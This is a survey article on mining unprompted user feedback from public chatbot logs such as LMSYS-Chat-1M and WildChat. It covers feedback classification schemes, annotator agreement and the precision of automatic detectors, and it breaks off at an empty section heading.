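# Naturally occurring feedback in public logs of conversations with language models

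## The public chat logs and the idea of mining them

Naturally occurring feedback is a user's unprompted reaction to a language model's response during a conversation. People thank a chatbot, tell it that it is wrong, ask it to redo part of the job, or rephrase their request. Since 2023 researchers have had large public logs of such conversations to search, and they soon began turning the reactions into training data.

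*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with a short exchange. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." That last line is a follow-up message, meaning any user message after the first in a conversation. Its polarity is negative, and its content is that the reply should have stopped after one word. Anyone who reads the exchange could write the answer the user wanted.

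Most reactions are less blunt. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who receives a plot and asks whether the model could label the y-axis. The user never calls the plot bad, but evidently wanted more from it.

### From a reaction to a training signal

Developers can use a judgement about a response in several ways. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect good responses and train a model to reproduce them. For the water question, the training example would be the question followed by "YES". SFT doesn't show the model what to avoid. A preference pair does, because it contains two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In this case, the pair would be "YES" and the longer sentence, with "YES" marked as better.

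One way to train on such pairs is to first train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to reflect how good people would find it. Conventional reward models learn their scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices people made, and a second round of training then pushes the chat model towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model itself to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before training, which keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

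Annotators usually decide which response is better, by ranking or scoring responses while they chat or afterwards. To compare a pair, an annotator has to read two answers, perhaps long or technical, to a question they might never have asked. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points to the substantial effort this takes, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) argues that the practice is costly and does not scale. The pool of people can also be very small. One widely used preference dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, has 338,704 conversations from 143 people.

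A cheaper substitute is the LLM judge, a language model that scores responses or chooses the better of two. But judges have their own biases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to prefer longer responses regardless of quality, so a judge could choose the wrong response in the water example.

Many chat products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Collecting clicks costs the developer almost nothing, but a click doesn't explain the user's judgment. A thumbs-down under the water answer would leave it unclear whether the user objected to the fact or the format. Developers can ask users for comments to find out, but Liu and colleagues warn that such requests can be disruptive. Unprompted feedback needs no interruption, because a user who corrects a model hopes to get a better answer. The same motive skews the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that correcting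 a model is much more useful to the user than thanking it. A log should therefore contain more complaints than praise.

One forerunner of the idea was the Self-Feeding Chatbot of Hancock and colleagues (2019), which estimated a user's satisfaction during the conversation and asked for feedback only when the estimate was low. It still had to ask, so Petrak and colleagues (2023) went a step closer by studying how users respond unprompted after a system makes an error. They annotated six existing dialogue datasets for these responses, but only Hancock's contained conversations between people and a model on open topics. Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted Petrak's response patterns into a five-category scheme, which Liu and colleagues also adopted. Both groups had access to hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations with general-purpose models, which the earlier researchers had lacked.

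### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

The companies that run chatbots hold far more conversations than any public log, but they rarely release them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a free chat website and published one million of its conversations, held from April to August 2023, as *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Visitors to the site, which hosted the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, could talk to a single model or put the same question to two models side by side. The log covers 25 models and 210,479 IP addresses, but nearly half of the conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, because Vicuna, an open model, was the site's default. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4. The site also collected some votes between competing models, but they were left out of this release, so anyone who wants the users' opinions has to look for them in the text.

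English is the dominant language in the log. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations with 1,498,473 user messages. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in total, while Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, list 65 for the same log. The difference probably has more to do with language-detection software than with the users.

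The conversations in WildChat come from two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI put them on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of models. Anyone could use them free and without an account, in exchange for letting the institute log and publish the conversations. The release that most of the early feedback research drew on runs from April 2023 to April 2024 and holds about a million conversations, with some 2.5 million exchanges (each a user message and a response). About half of the conversations are in English.

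Visitors to the LMSYS site often came to test models. Liu and colleagues describe their conversations as shorter than those in WildChat, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks; WildChat's users gave longer, more complex instructions that were closer to real needs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* likewise treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions. The difference matters to anyone looking for feedback, because a person testing a model may type "are you sure?" just to see whether it will change its answer.

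The newer release of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its standard version contains 3,199,860 conversations in 76 languages and omits another 1.54 million that were toxic. Much of this is repetition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates and was left with 2,869,082 conversations, of which 758,979 were already in the earlier release. About 1.02 million of the new ones were in English, and a filter for frequently repeated wording cut those to 247,830. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, traced huge spikes late in the period to what looks like automated traffic, with the same template submitted repeatedly for tasks such as translation. They limited their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024.

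It is also unclear exactly which models wrote the responses. About a quarter of the distinct conversations come from the earlier release, and so from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* attributes 90% of the conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which cannot be right for the whole set.

| Log | Period | Conversations | Models | Exchanges per conversation |
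|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 25, mostly Vicuna | 2.0 |
| WildChat, earlier release | April 2023–April 2024 | about 1 million | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | about 2.5 |
| WildChat-4.8M, standard version | to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | GPT family, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini | 1.61 |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | 142,808 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | 4.62 |

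For this purpose the last column matters more than the number of conversations. When a conversation has only one exchange, the log looks the same whether the user was satisfied or gave up. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore dropped single-exchange conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which left 334,319, or about a third, with roughly a million follow-up messages, or three per conversation. The median conversation in WildChat-4.8M also has a single exchange, according to Yan and colleagues. The whole release contains just under two million follow-up messages, many of them presumably from the automated traffic.

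Users don't always express their reactions in a follow-up message. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a WildChat user who worked on one story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington across more than 30 conversations, often by changing the prompt and starting again. A search of follow-up messages misses those restarts, and it would not be obvious how to interpret them. Gupta and colleagues attribute some of this behaviour to dissatisfaction but think many such users simply enjoy endless variations on a story.

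Heavy users like this one skew the whole log. Of WildChat's English conversations that ask for fiction, more than 80% come from 2% of users. When Gupta and colleagues allowed only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the log fell from 34% to 7.1%. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat conversations most resembled those of Copilot's most active users. Feedback from WildChat may therefore reflect the tastes of a fairly small and experienced group, unless researchers limit how much each user contributes.

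### Consent, privacy and licences

Visitors to the LMSYS site had to accept terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations. WildChat asks for consent twice, and the second pop-up reads, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Gupta and colleagues still wonder how many people read it or understood what it implied.

Neither log is safely anonymous. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations with identifying details, though they deliberately kept unsafe ones for safety research. WildChat's creators replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address, and ran software to remove names, email addresses and similar details, but the software missed a good deal. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English WildChat conversations and detected personal information in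 over 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic such as sexual preferences or drug use. The 70% figure overstates the harm, because the detector also picked up names in stories, which may be fictional, and mistook some code for web addresses. But the sample also contained access tokens for online services such as Telegram, and a real passport number. WildChat's creators took steps to remove the additional material after the researchers alerted them.

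WildChat-4.8M carries the ODC-By licence, which permits reuse with attribution. The terms for the other logs vary. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) puts existing datasets, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena conversations, into one format, for a total of over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Most of these datasets had open licences, but users of the collection have to check each one, and at the time they had to accept terms before downloading the WildChat and Chatbot Arena data.

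ShareLM also has a browser plugin that lets people donate their conversations. The plugin keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete it or rate it thumbs up or down. Users can still request deletion later, but by then somebody has very likely downloaded a copy. ShareChat gives users less control because Yan and colleagues assembled it from links that people had made public on five commercial platforms. It has longer conversations, but only those that somebody thought worth sharing.

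### Other models' answers

Public logs also become dated as training data, because their responses come from whichever models the site offered at the time, and researchers usually want to improve a different one. Responses from a model other than the one being trained are called off-policy data. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for instance, trained Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An exact correction for the mismatch would require the probabilities that the original models gave to each piece of text, which WildChat does not include, so they used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased. A user's complaint may also concern a mistake that the newer model would never make.

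An early experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of how much the source of the responses matters. They fine-tuned the same small model, Llama2-7B, on two selections from their log. The first had 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the second had 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes. On MT-Bench, a set of questions on which an LLM judge scores the answers out of ten, the first version got 6.03 and the second 5.86, up from 3.95 for the original model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they got 47.7% and 45.0%. The second selection contained little more than half as much text, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of data, but the users' approval had evidently not made up for the weaker models. Zheng and colleagues suggested keeping the best of the users' prompts and generating higher-quality answers to them.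 Several later projects did much the same, but also used the users' complaints as a guide.

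## How feedback messages are classified

Researchers must decide which messages count as complaints before they can train on them. At least five groups have written schemes for sorting follow-up messages, and the same message can count as a complaint in one scheme and a good sign in another.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that an annotator could read off the text without guessing at the user's mood. They settled on five.

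| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the previous request again, in the same or different words | "Actually, I wanted..." |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains what was wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something that the response should have contained, or for confirmation | "Are you sure?" |
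| Positive feedback | Thanks the model or confirms that it did well | "Thank you!" |

The first four categories are negative. The distinctions between categories can be fine, and the examples for the first two are almost identical. In principle, a user who repeats or rephrases ignores the response and asks again as if the conversation had just begun, while a user who corrects the model refers to what it got wrong. The difference between the second and third categories matters for training because a correction helps a developer produce a better response, while "that's incorrect" only marks the old one as bad.

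The negative categories come from Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, who also marked the system's errors in the dialogues they annotated. Their scheme included another type, "ignore and continue", for users who carried on without mentioning an error. According to an excerpt from the paper on HackerNoon, a technology site, this was the most frequent response in randomly selected dialogues, with 42 cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because silence contains no feedback and because nobody had marked the errors in LMSYS-Chat-1M. As a result, a user who notices a mistake and moves on can no longer be told apart from one who is content. They also added a category for positive feedback.

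### Scales of satisfaction

Two other groups sort messages by how satisfied the user seems. SPUR, an earlier method from Lin and colleagues (2024), uses GPT-4 to read conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and describe the patterns that went with each rating. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts these patterns into nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction.

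Gratitude and praise are the clearest signs of satisfaction. Six others are inferred from the user's behaviour: the user follows the model's advice, jokes with it, shares personal details, acknowledges an explanation, shows curiosity after learning something, or ends on a positive note without asking for more. The ninth, "getting there", applies when a response has improved but still falls short.

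Signs of dissatisfaction include expressing frustration, asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error, or implying that the model ignored a request. Users may also want more detail or a different style, as in "could write it more precisely and not too elementary?", or find the service worse than before or worse than another tool. The last two signs are "no engagement", when the user doesn't answer the model's questions, and "unrealistic expectation", when the user won't accept what the model cannot do. The list covers much more than Don-Yehiya's but requires more guesswork, since a user who doesn't answer a model's question may have found it unnecessary.

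The WildReward scale of Peng and colleagues has five levels, which run from worst to best:

- explicit rejection: "You didn't answer my question."
- error correction: "I asked for Python, not C++."
- neutral ambiguity: "How does this apply to Y?"
- positive engagement: "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"
- explicit satisfaction: "Thanks, this solves it."

Peng and colleagues need the levels to be ordered because they train a reward model to predict a score. They discard the messages that remain neutral.

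### What the user does next

The remaining two schemes focus more on what the user is trying to do than on the user's mood. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort messages into four types, mainly by whether the user still wants the same thing. A message that asks for something else is a new request, as when someone who wanted advice on talking to a girl then writes "teach me speak english". A message that pursues the same goal is a re-attempt, with or without feedback. "i said 2000 + word" is a re-attempt with feedback. A user who asked for prompts to design phone wallpaper, and then asked again with only the word "Best" added, made a re-attempt without feedback, since the model could learn little from that about what to change. The fourth type is praise and thanks.

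*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on the linguistic concept of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. The scheme labels what both the user and the model do towards grounding, and divides these acts into three groups.

Advancing acts signal understanding. They include the expected next move in a conversation, acknowledgements such as "I understand", and follow-ups that build on what came before, such as "Can you make it longer?". Disambiguating acts leave it uncertain whether the two sides understand each other. They include clarifications, such as "What did you mean by that?", and overresponses, which give more than the other side asked for and come almost entirely from models.

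Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding. In a repair, the user corrects it directly ("Just give me the story, nothing else"), while in a reformulation the user rewords the request. In a restart, the user opens a new session within 30 minutes with a corrected or reworded version of the earlier request. None of the other four schemes covers restarts.

### One conversation under five schemes

A WildChat conversation that Jin and colleagues reproduce shows how far the schemes can diverge. A user asks for 20 themes for a children's summer camp and gets a list. The user then writes "give me 20 more make them creative", gets a second list, and writes "give me 20 more". Jin and colleagues labeled both follow-up messages themselves. The labels in the other rows below come from applying each group's definitions, and an annotator could dispute some of those labels.

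| Scheme | "give me 20 more make them creative" | "give me 20 more" |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Repeat or rephrase (negative) | Repeat or rephrase (negative), or no feedback |
| Shi and colleagues | Revision (dissatisfied) | Revision (dissatisfied), or no label |
| Jin and colleagues | Re-attempt with feedback | Re-attempt without feedback |
| Peng and colleagues | Neutral ambiguity | Neutral ambiguity |
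| Shaikh and colleagues | Follow-up (signals understanding) | Follow-up (signals understanding) |

"Make them creative" suggests that the first list was dull, so the first three schemes classify the message as a complaint. Peng's scale rates it as neutral because the user neither criticises the list nor shows emotion. Shaikh's scheme classifies it as a sign that the conversation is going well.

The second message is harder to interpret. Jin's label implies another try at the same task, and perhaps the new list was no better. But a user who asks for 20 more ideas after receiving 40 may have liked them and wanted more.

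### Is a follow-up question a complaint?

The schemes conflict most over follow-up questions. In another of Jin's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular, apparently fictional, world. After a long answer, the user asks how the different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues call this a re-attempt with feedback, because it reveals a perspective the user values, which a future answer could include. This label implies that the first answer could be improved, although the user found no fault with it. Under Shaikh's definitions, the same question is a follow-up and implies that the user understood the answer. Among Shi's signs, it could be "insufficient detail" or, if the user seems curious and pleased, "learning", which have opposite polarities.

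Don-Yehiya and colleagues would classify the question as a request for clarification, and so as negative feedback, if the first answer should have covered social classes. They place this category between praise and the other complaints, because the user's question implies that the response was at least heading in the right direction. They also expect such requests to become more frequent as models improve. If they are right, a growing share of the "negative feedback" in future logs will concern responses that were mostly fine.

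Peng and colleagues start from the opposite intuition, that someone who asks a relevant question is engaged with the answer, so they describe such questions as implicit positive feedback. But they instruct the labelling model to treat a bare question as neutral, and to label a message as positive engagement only if it shows clear positive emotion and meaningfully extends the topic. They also warn the model that users often ask follow-up questions when they are dissatisfied.

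A bare question can still be labelled positive in two ways. First, when a message is unclear, the instructions let the labelling model assess the response and choose positive engagement if it was good or rejection if it was poor. The label then reflects the model's opinion of the response rather than the user's. Second, a later step relabels neutral messages as positive if they closely resemble a nearby message in which the user was pleased.

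In Peng's sample of WildChat, about 82% of follow-up messages were neutral, and a manual check suggested that about 14% of those were relevant follow-up questions. These questions would make up about one in nine follow-up messages, compared with one in a hundred that contained open praise. Counting them all as positive would greatly change the balance of positive and negative feedback, and counting them all as negative would add many complaints.

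The schemes use similar terms differently, which makes them harder to compare. In Shaikh's scheme, a clarification resolves what somebody meant, and a request for additional information is a follow-up. Don-Yehiya's "ask for clarification" covers requests for missing information, so it overlaps with both. When Liu and colleagues matched the two schemes, they left out Shaikh's follow-ups because they didn't consider them feedback. Yet in their opening example, a user asks whether the model could label the y-axis, which seems to be such a follow-up.

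Neutral is probably the safest label for a bare follow-up question. To label it a complaint, an annotator has to decide that the first answer should have covered the point, and the user may not have thought so.

### New requests, changed minds and mixed messages

It can also be unclear whether a message concerns the previous response. One user in the LMSYS log told a model, "I am interested to know how you work". The model gave a general description and invited more specific questions, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered this a new request. Their automatic method marked it as a request for clarification, and they concede that the question might point to something missing from the conversation.

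Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a rephrased request as negative feedback, but Jin and colleagues classify a message as a new request if it "substantially reformulates" the original. Jin's scheme is therefore more likely to miss a user's frustration the more thoroughly the user rewrites the prompt. The scheme also doesn't count a message as a re-attempt just because it stays on the same subject. One user asked how to say a sentence in Viennese dialect and then asked for a different sentence. Jin and colleagues count the second message as a new request, which seems right, since the user gave no sign that the first translation had failed.

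None of the five schemes has a separate category for users who change their minds. One user who had asked for "a 2000 word essay" later wrote "i said 2000 + word", which looks like a plain correction but adds a plus sign to the original request. Jin and colleagues think the plus sign may just be a habit of speech. The complaint was probably fair anyway, because the essay was about 9,500 characters long, or perhaps 1,500 words. If the essay had been exactly 2,000 words, the user would have been faulting the model for following its instructions.

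Other users discover from the response that their request was ambiguous. Liu and colleagues' instructions for automatic labelling include "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" as an example of rephrasing. The user is explaining a word that the model may have interpreted reasonably, but the message still counts as negative feedback. By contrast, the user in Peng's example, "I asked for Python, not C++", had named the language and the model got it wrong.

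Shi and colleagues partly separate the two situations with a second set of labels. Besides satisfaction and dissatisfaction, they record whether a message comments on the response, refines an unclear instruction, continues the topic or starts a new one. A developer could use the refinement label to set aside cases in which the request was unclear, because training against the original response could penalise a sensible answer.

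Some messages contain more than one reaction. Liu and colleagues found five among 443 user messages, including "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They regard the first half of this message as positive and the second half as negative. Their scheme allows only one label per message, so they rank the negative categories by how informative they are: correction first, then an error pointed out without correction, then a request for clarification, then rephrasing. This ranking doesn't determine how to label the example, because the accompanying rules state that positive and negative labels never overlap.

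Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling parts of messages, so praise and a complaint in the same message can each have a label. Shi and colleagues allow several labels per message, and their "getting there" label often needs a dissatisfaction label beside it. Only five of the 443 messages contain mixed reactions, too few to affect the overall counts much. These messages may still be useful in training because they separate what the user liked from what was missing.

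### How far annotators agree

Four of the groups had people label the same conversations separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 30% of messages as feedback. If they chose at random, both would mark 9% of messages (0.3 × 0.3) and neither would mark 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

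| Group | What the annotators decided | Conversations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Feedback or none | 68 | 0.65 |
| Liu and colleagues | Feedback or none | about 54 | 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | Positive, negative or none | about 54 | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Five categories or none | about 54 | 0.60 |
| Shi and colleagues | Signs of satisfaction | 50 | 0.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | Signs of dissatisfaction | 50 | 0.54 |
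| Shaikh and colleagues | Grounding acts | 30 | 0.71 |

Liu's annotators had a higher kappa with three labels than with two, because splitting feedback into positive and negative lowers the agreement expected by chance, and people rarely confuse thanks with a complaint. Kappa falls to 0.60 when annotators also have to decide what kind of complaint it is. Polarity is therefore more reliable than the finer categories.

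Don-Yehiya's annotators also agreed fairly well on the categories, choosing the same one 79% of the time when both saw feedback in a message. That figure isn't corrected for chance. If both annotators used the five categories in the proportions found in the study's full sample, they would agree by chance about 25% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.72. Both figures leave out messages in which only one annotator saw feedback, which were presumably the hardest.

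Shi's results are less encouraging for training on complaints, because the annotators agreed less on dissatisfaction (0.54) than on satisfaction (0.70). All the samples are small, and in most cases the annotators included the researchers who had chosen or designed the categories. Kappa measures only whether annotators interpreted the users in the same way, so they could agree and still be wrong. Shi's scheme is at least indirectly connected to the users' own judgments, because SPUR uses clicks.

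Shaikh's agreement score of 0.71 is not quite comparable with the other figures, because the annotators reached it only after discussing their disagreements and relabelling the messages. Much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

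## How feedback is found automatically

People have labelled at most a few hundred of these conversations by hand. To get enough feedback for training, researchers have a language model label the rest, then compare a sample of its labels with human labels.

### The first extraction pipeline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M in four steps:

1. They dropped every conversation with a single exchange.
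2. They gave each remaining conversation to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with a description and a short example of each of their five categories.
3. Mixtral returned the category of each piece of feedback and the user's exact words, in JSON, a format that other programs can read.
4. A script checked that the quoted words appeared in one of the user's messages and that the category was one of the five. It discarded anything that failed.

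The last step guards against invented quotations. It guarantees that the user wrote the words, but not that they are feedback.

The team also tried GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat, another open model, and found Mixtral better than both. Adding fully worked examples to the prompt seemed to confuse Mixtral, probably because the conversations were long and it had trouble telling them apart. Each conversation took about ten seconds on one graphics processor, which adds up to about 39 days for the whole log.

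### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its finds that are real, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured both on 223 conversations in which one of them had marked 101 pieces of feedback. Mixtral reported 134, and 58 of those were correct:

precision = 58 / 134 = 0.43

recall = 58 / 101 = 0.57

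Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a recall of 0.58, presumably because they averaged over 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The resampling also gave margins of error of 0.05 for precision and 0.06 for recall.

Mixtral also chose the right category for 38 of the 58. If only finds with the right category count, precision falls to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. Mixtral never used the category for errors pointed out without a correction, which the annotator had used 13 times, but it never confused praise with a complaint. Its labels are therefore safer for training that only separates praise from complaints than for training that depends on the type of complaint.

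The precision of 0.43 may be slightly too low. A quotation counted as correct only if it lay inside the passage the annotator had marked and was at least half as long as that passage, so one that extended even a few words beyond it counted as an error. The researchers also considered many of the 76 wrong finds debatable, and their human annotators did not always agree on what was feedback.

On the full log, the pipeline extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from 115,312 conversations. If 43% are real, that is about 75,000 pieces, or between 66,000 and 84,000 given the margin of error. About 49,000 of them would also have the right category. If recall was also the same, the pipeline missed about 56,000 more.

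These are rough estimates, because the 223 test conversations came from the first 300 multi-exchange conversations in the log, not a random sample. The researchers also removed offensive and non-English conversations from the test, but ran the pipeline on conversations in all the log's languages.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a dataset with this many errors can still be useful. With so many conversations available, a developer can train on a large, noisy set or discard most of it and keep only the clearest cases. The second option requires a way to identify those cases, and the researchers' own attempt failed.

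### Changing the prompt

That attempt was one of three variations on the prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Mixtral to rate its confidence in each result from 1 to 5, hoping to discard the doubtful ones. It gave more than 96% of the results a 5. Most of the rest were "no feedback" entries or entries it had made up, which the script would have removed anyway.

In another variation they removed the categories and asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, with a score from 1 to 5. Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched a passage the annotator had marked. It often quoted the user's original request, such as an instruction to write a toy database, which can't be a reaction because it came before any response. The strict matching rule may explain part of this, since quoting a whole message doesn't count as a match if the annotator marked only half of it. But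 Mixtral returned about three passages per conversation, so it was evidently quoting almost anything.

The third variation kept only two categories, rephrasing and praise, which the researchers expected to be easier. Precision for praise was 0.5, though the test set contains only nine cases of it. Precision for rephrasing was 0.43, or 0.17 when the category also had to be correct, partly because Mixtral made up new categories such as "Ask for Examples". Mixtral seems to have needed the full list, perhaps because it forces a label or makes one up when a message fits none of the available categories.

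### Excerpts and whole conversations

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and compared it with Don-Yehiya's prompt on the same model. The new prompt includes four worked examples and requires a label for every user message after the first, including "no feedback" where that applies.

Liu and colleagues ran two tests. The "sparse" test uses Don-Yehiya's annotations, cut into excerpts that each contain a request, a response and a follow-up message that is always feedback. For the "dense" test, they labelled every follow-up message in about 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The dense test is closer to real use, because a detector has to find the feedback in long conversations without flagging ordinary messages.

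| | Excerpts, old prompt | Excerpts, new prompt | Whole conversations, old prompt | Whole conversations, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84.2% | 100% | 76.0% | 61.1% |
| Recall | 44.9% | 69.2% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy, feedback or none | 41.4% | 81.1% | 31.5% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy, positive, negative or none | 45.3% | 60.2% | 30.1% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy, five categories or none | 43.2% | 47.4% | 22.3% | 49.0% |

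On excerpts, the new prompt found 74 of the 107 feedback messages and the old one found 48, so recall rose from 45% to 69%. Accuracy rose more, from 41.4% to 81.1%, but recall is the fairer comparison because the new prompt's accuracy score also includes 68 messages without feedback that GPT-4o-mini correctly did not flag, while the old prompt's score includes no such messages.

On whole conversations, recall with the new prompt drops to 35.9%, so GPT-4o-mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback. Precision drops to 61.1%.

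With the new prompt, accuracy on whole conversations is 41.6% with two labels and 55.4% with three. If both scores come from the same answers, the two-label score cannot be lower, because merging positive and negative into "feedback" can only turn wrong answers into right ones. For instance, mistaking thanks for a complaint is an error with three labels but not with two.

The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues calculated the two scores on different sets of messages. In the two-label results for the new prompt, 67% of the scored messages contain feedback, but the averages in the three-label results are only possible if about 75% of the messages contain none. The new prompt's effect also differs between the two sets of results. With two labels, it found more feedback than the old prompt but with lower precision, whereas with three labels it found fewer of the complaints (58%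 instead of 70%) but with higher precision (30% instead of 19%).

The results are poor with both two labels and three. Taken literally, the two-label results mean that GPT-4o-mini flagged 36% of the messages with feedback and 47% of those without. That is worse than guessing, which suggests an error in the scoring. In the three-label results, only 30% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labelled as complaints were complaints. Its labels were right 55.4% of the time, while always answering "no feedback" would have been right about 75% of the time. These figures imply a kappa of only about 0.1 between the model and the human labels, compared with 0.74 between Liu's annotators on the same three labels.

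Liu and colleagues knew that accuracy varied between categories, and used their manual labels to study where in a conversation feedback occurs. For their training experiments, they needed 20,000 conversations per dataset, so they had to rely on the detector. If the three-label figures are right, users had not complained about most of the responses in their "negative feedback" data.

### Learning the signs from users' clicks

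Researchers wrote the categories in the prompts above. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns its categories from users' thumb ratings instead. This method, Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), is the source of Shi's signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction.

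Once GPT-4 has described the patterns that go with each rating, repeated prompting generalises them into two lists, or rubrics, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. A model can then apply the rubrics to conversations that nobody rated. In a prompt from *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the model receives both rubrics and a conversation, lists the numbers of the items that match, and gives a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied with a one-sentence reason. It must also state its confidence from 0 to 1, but Mixtral's string of fives suggests that this number may not be very useful.

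SPUR can also produce a score. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, which gives a result between −100 and 100.

SPUR depends on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which have no neutral option, and the users who give them may differ from those who don't. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) notes that SPUR predicts only satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and had to treat scores within a chosen distance of zero as neutral to test it on dialogues with three labels. The lack of a neutral label is a serious gap for public chat logs, where many follow-up messages express no opinion.

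Shi and colleagues adapted the rubrics by adding an option for messages that match none of the signs. They also applied them to individual messages, so that they could tell which response had caused a reaction. GPT-4 labelled each message in WildChat's multi-exchange conversations, and in the same pass wrote a summary and recorded the topic, the user's intent and the message's relation to the previous exchange.

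To check the labels, annotators marked 50 conversations with more than 500 messages, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each. GPT-4 compares with those answers as follows:

| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Kappa, GPT-4 and the final human labels | 0.69 | 0.50 |
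| Kappa, between annotators | 0.70 | 0.54 |

GPT-4's agreement with the final labels was almost as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. When it marked a message as dissatisfied, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the dissatisfied messages. This balance is probably better for training than Mixtral's, because a missed complaint only makes the dataset smaller, while a wrongly detected one teaches the model to avoid a response that nobody objected to.

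However, the 50 sampled conversations seem to contain many more complaints than the rest of WildChat. The figures imply that GPT-4 marked about 17% of the sampled messages as dissatisfied, compared with 27,711 of 628,467 in the whole log (4.4%, or about 9% if the total also counts the model's responses). Precision usually falls when complaints are rarer, because there are more ordinary messages to mislabel, so precision on the full dataset is probably below 83%.

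### Newer detectors

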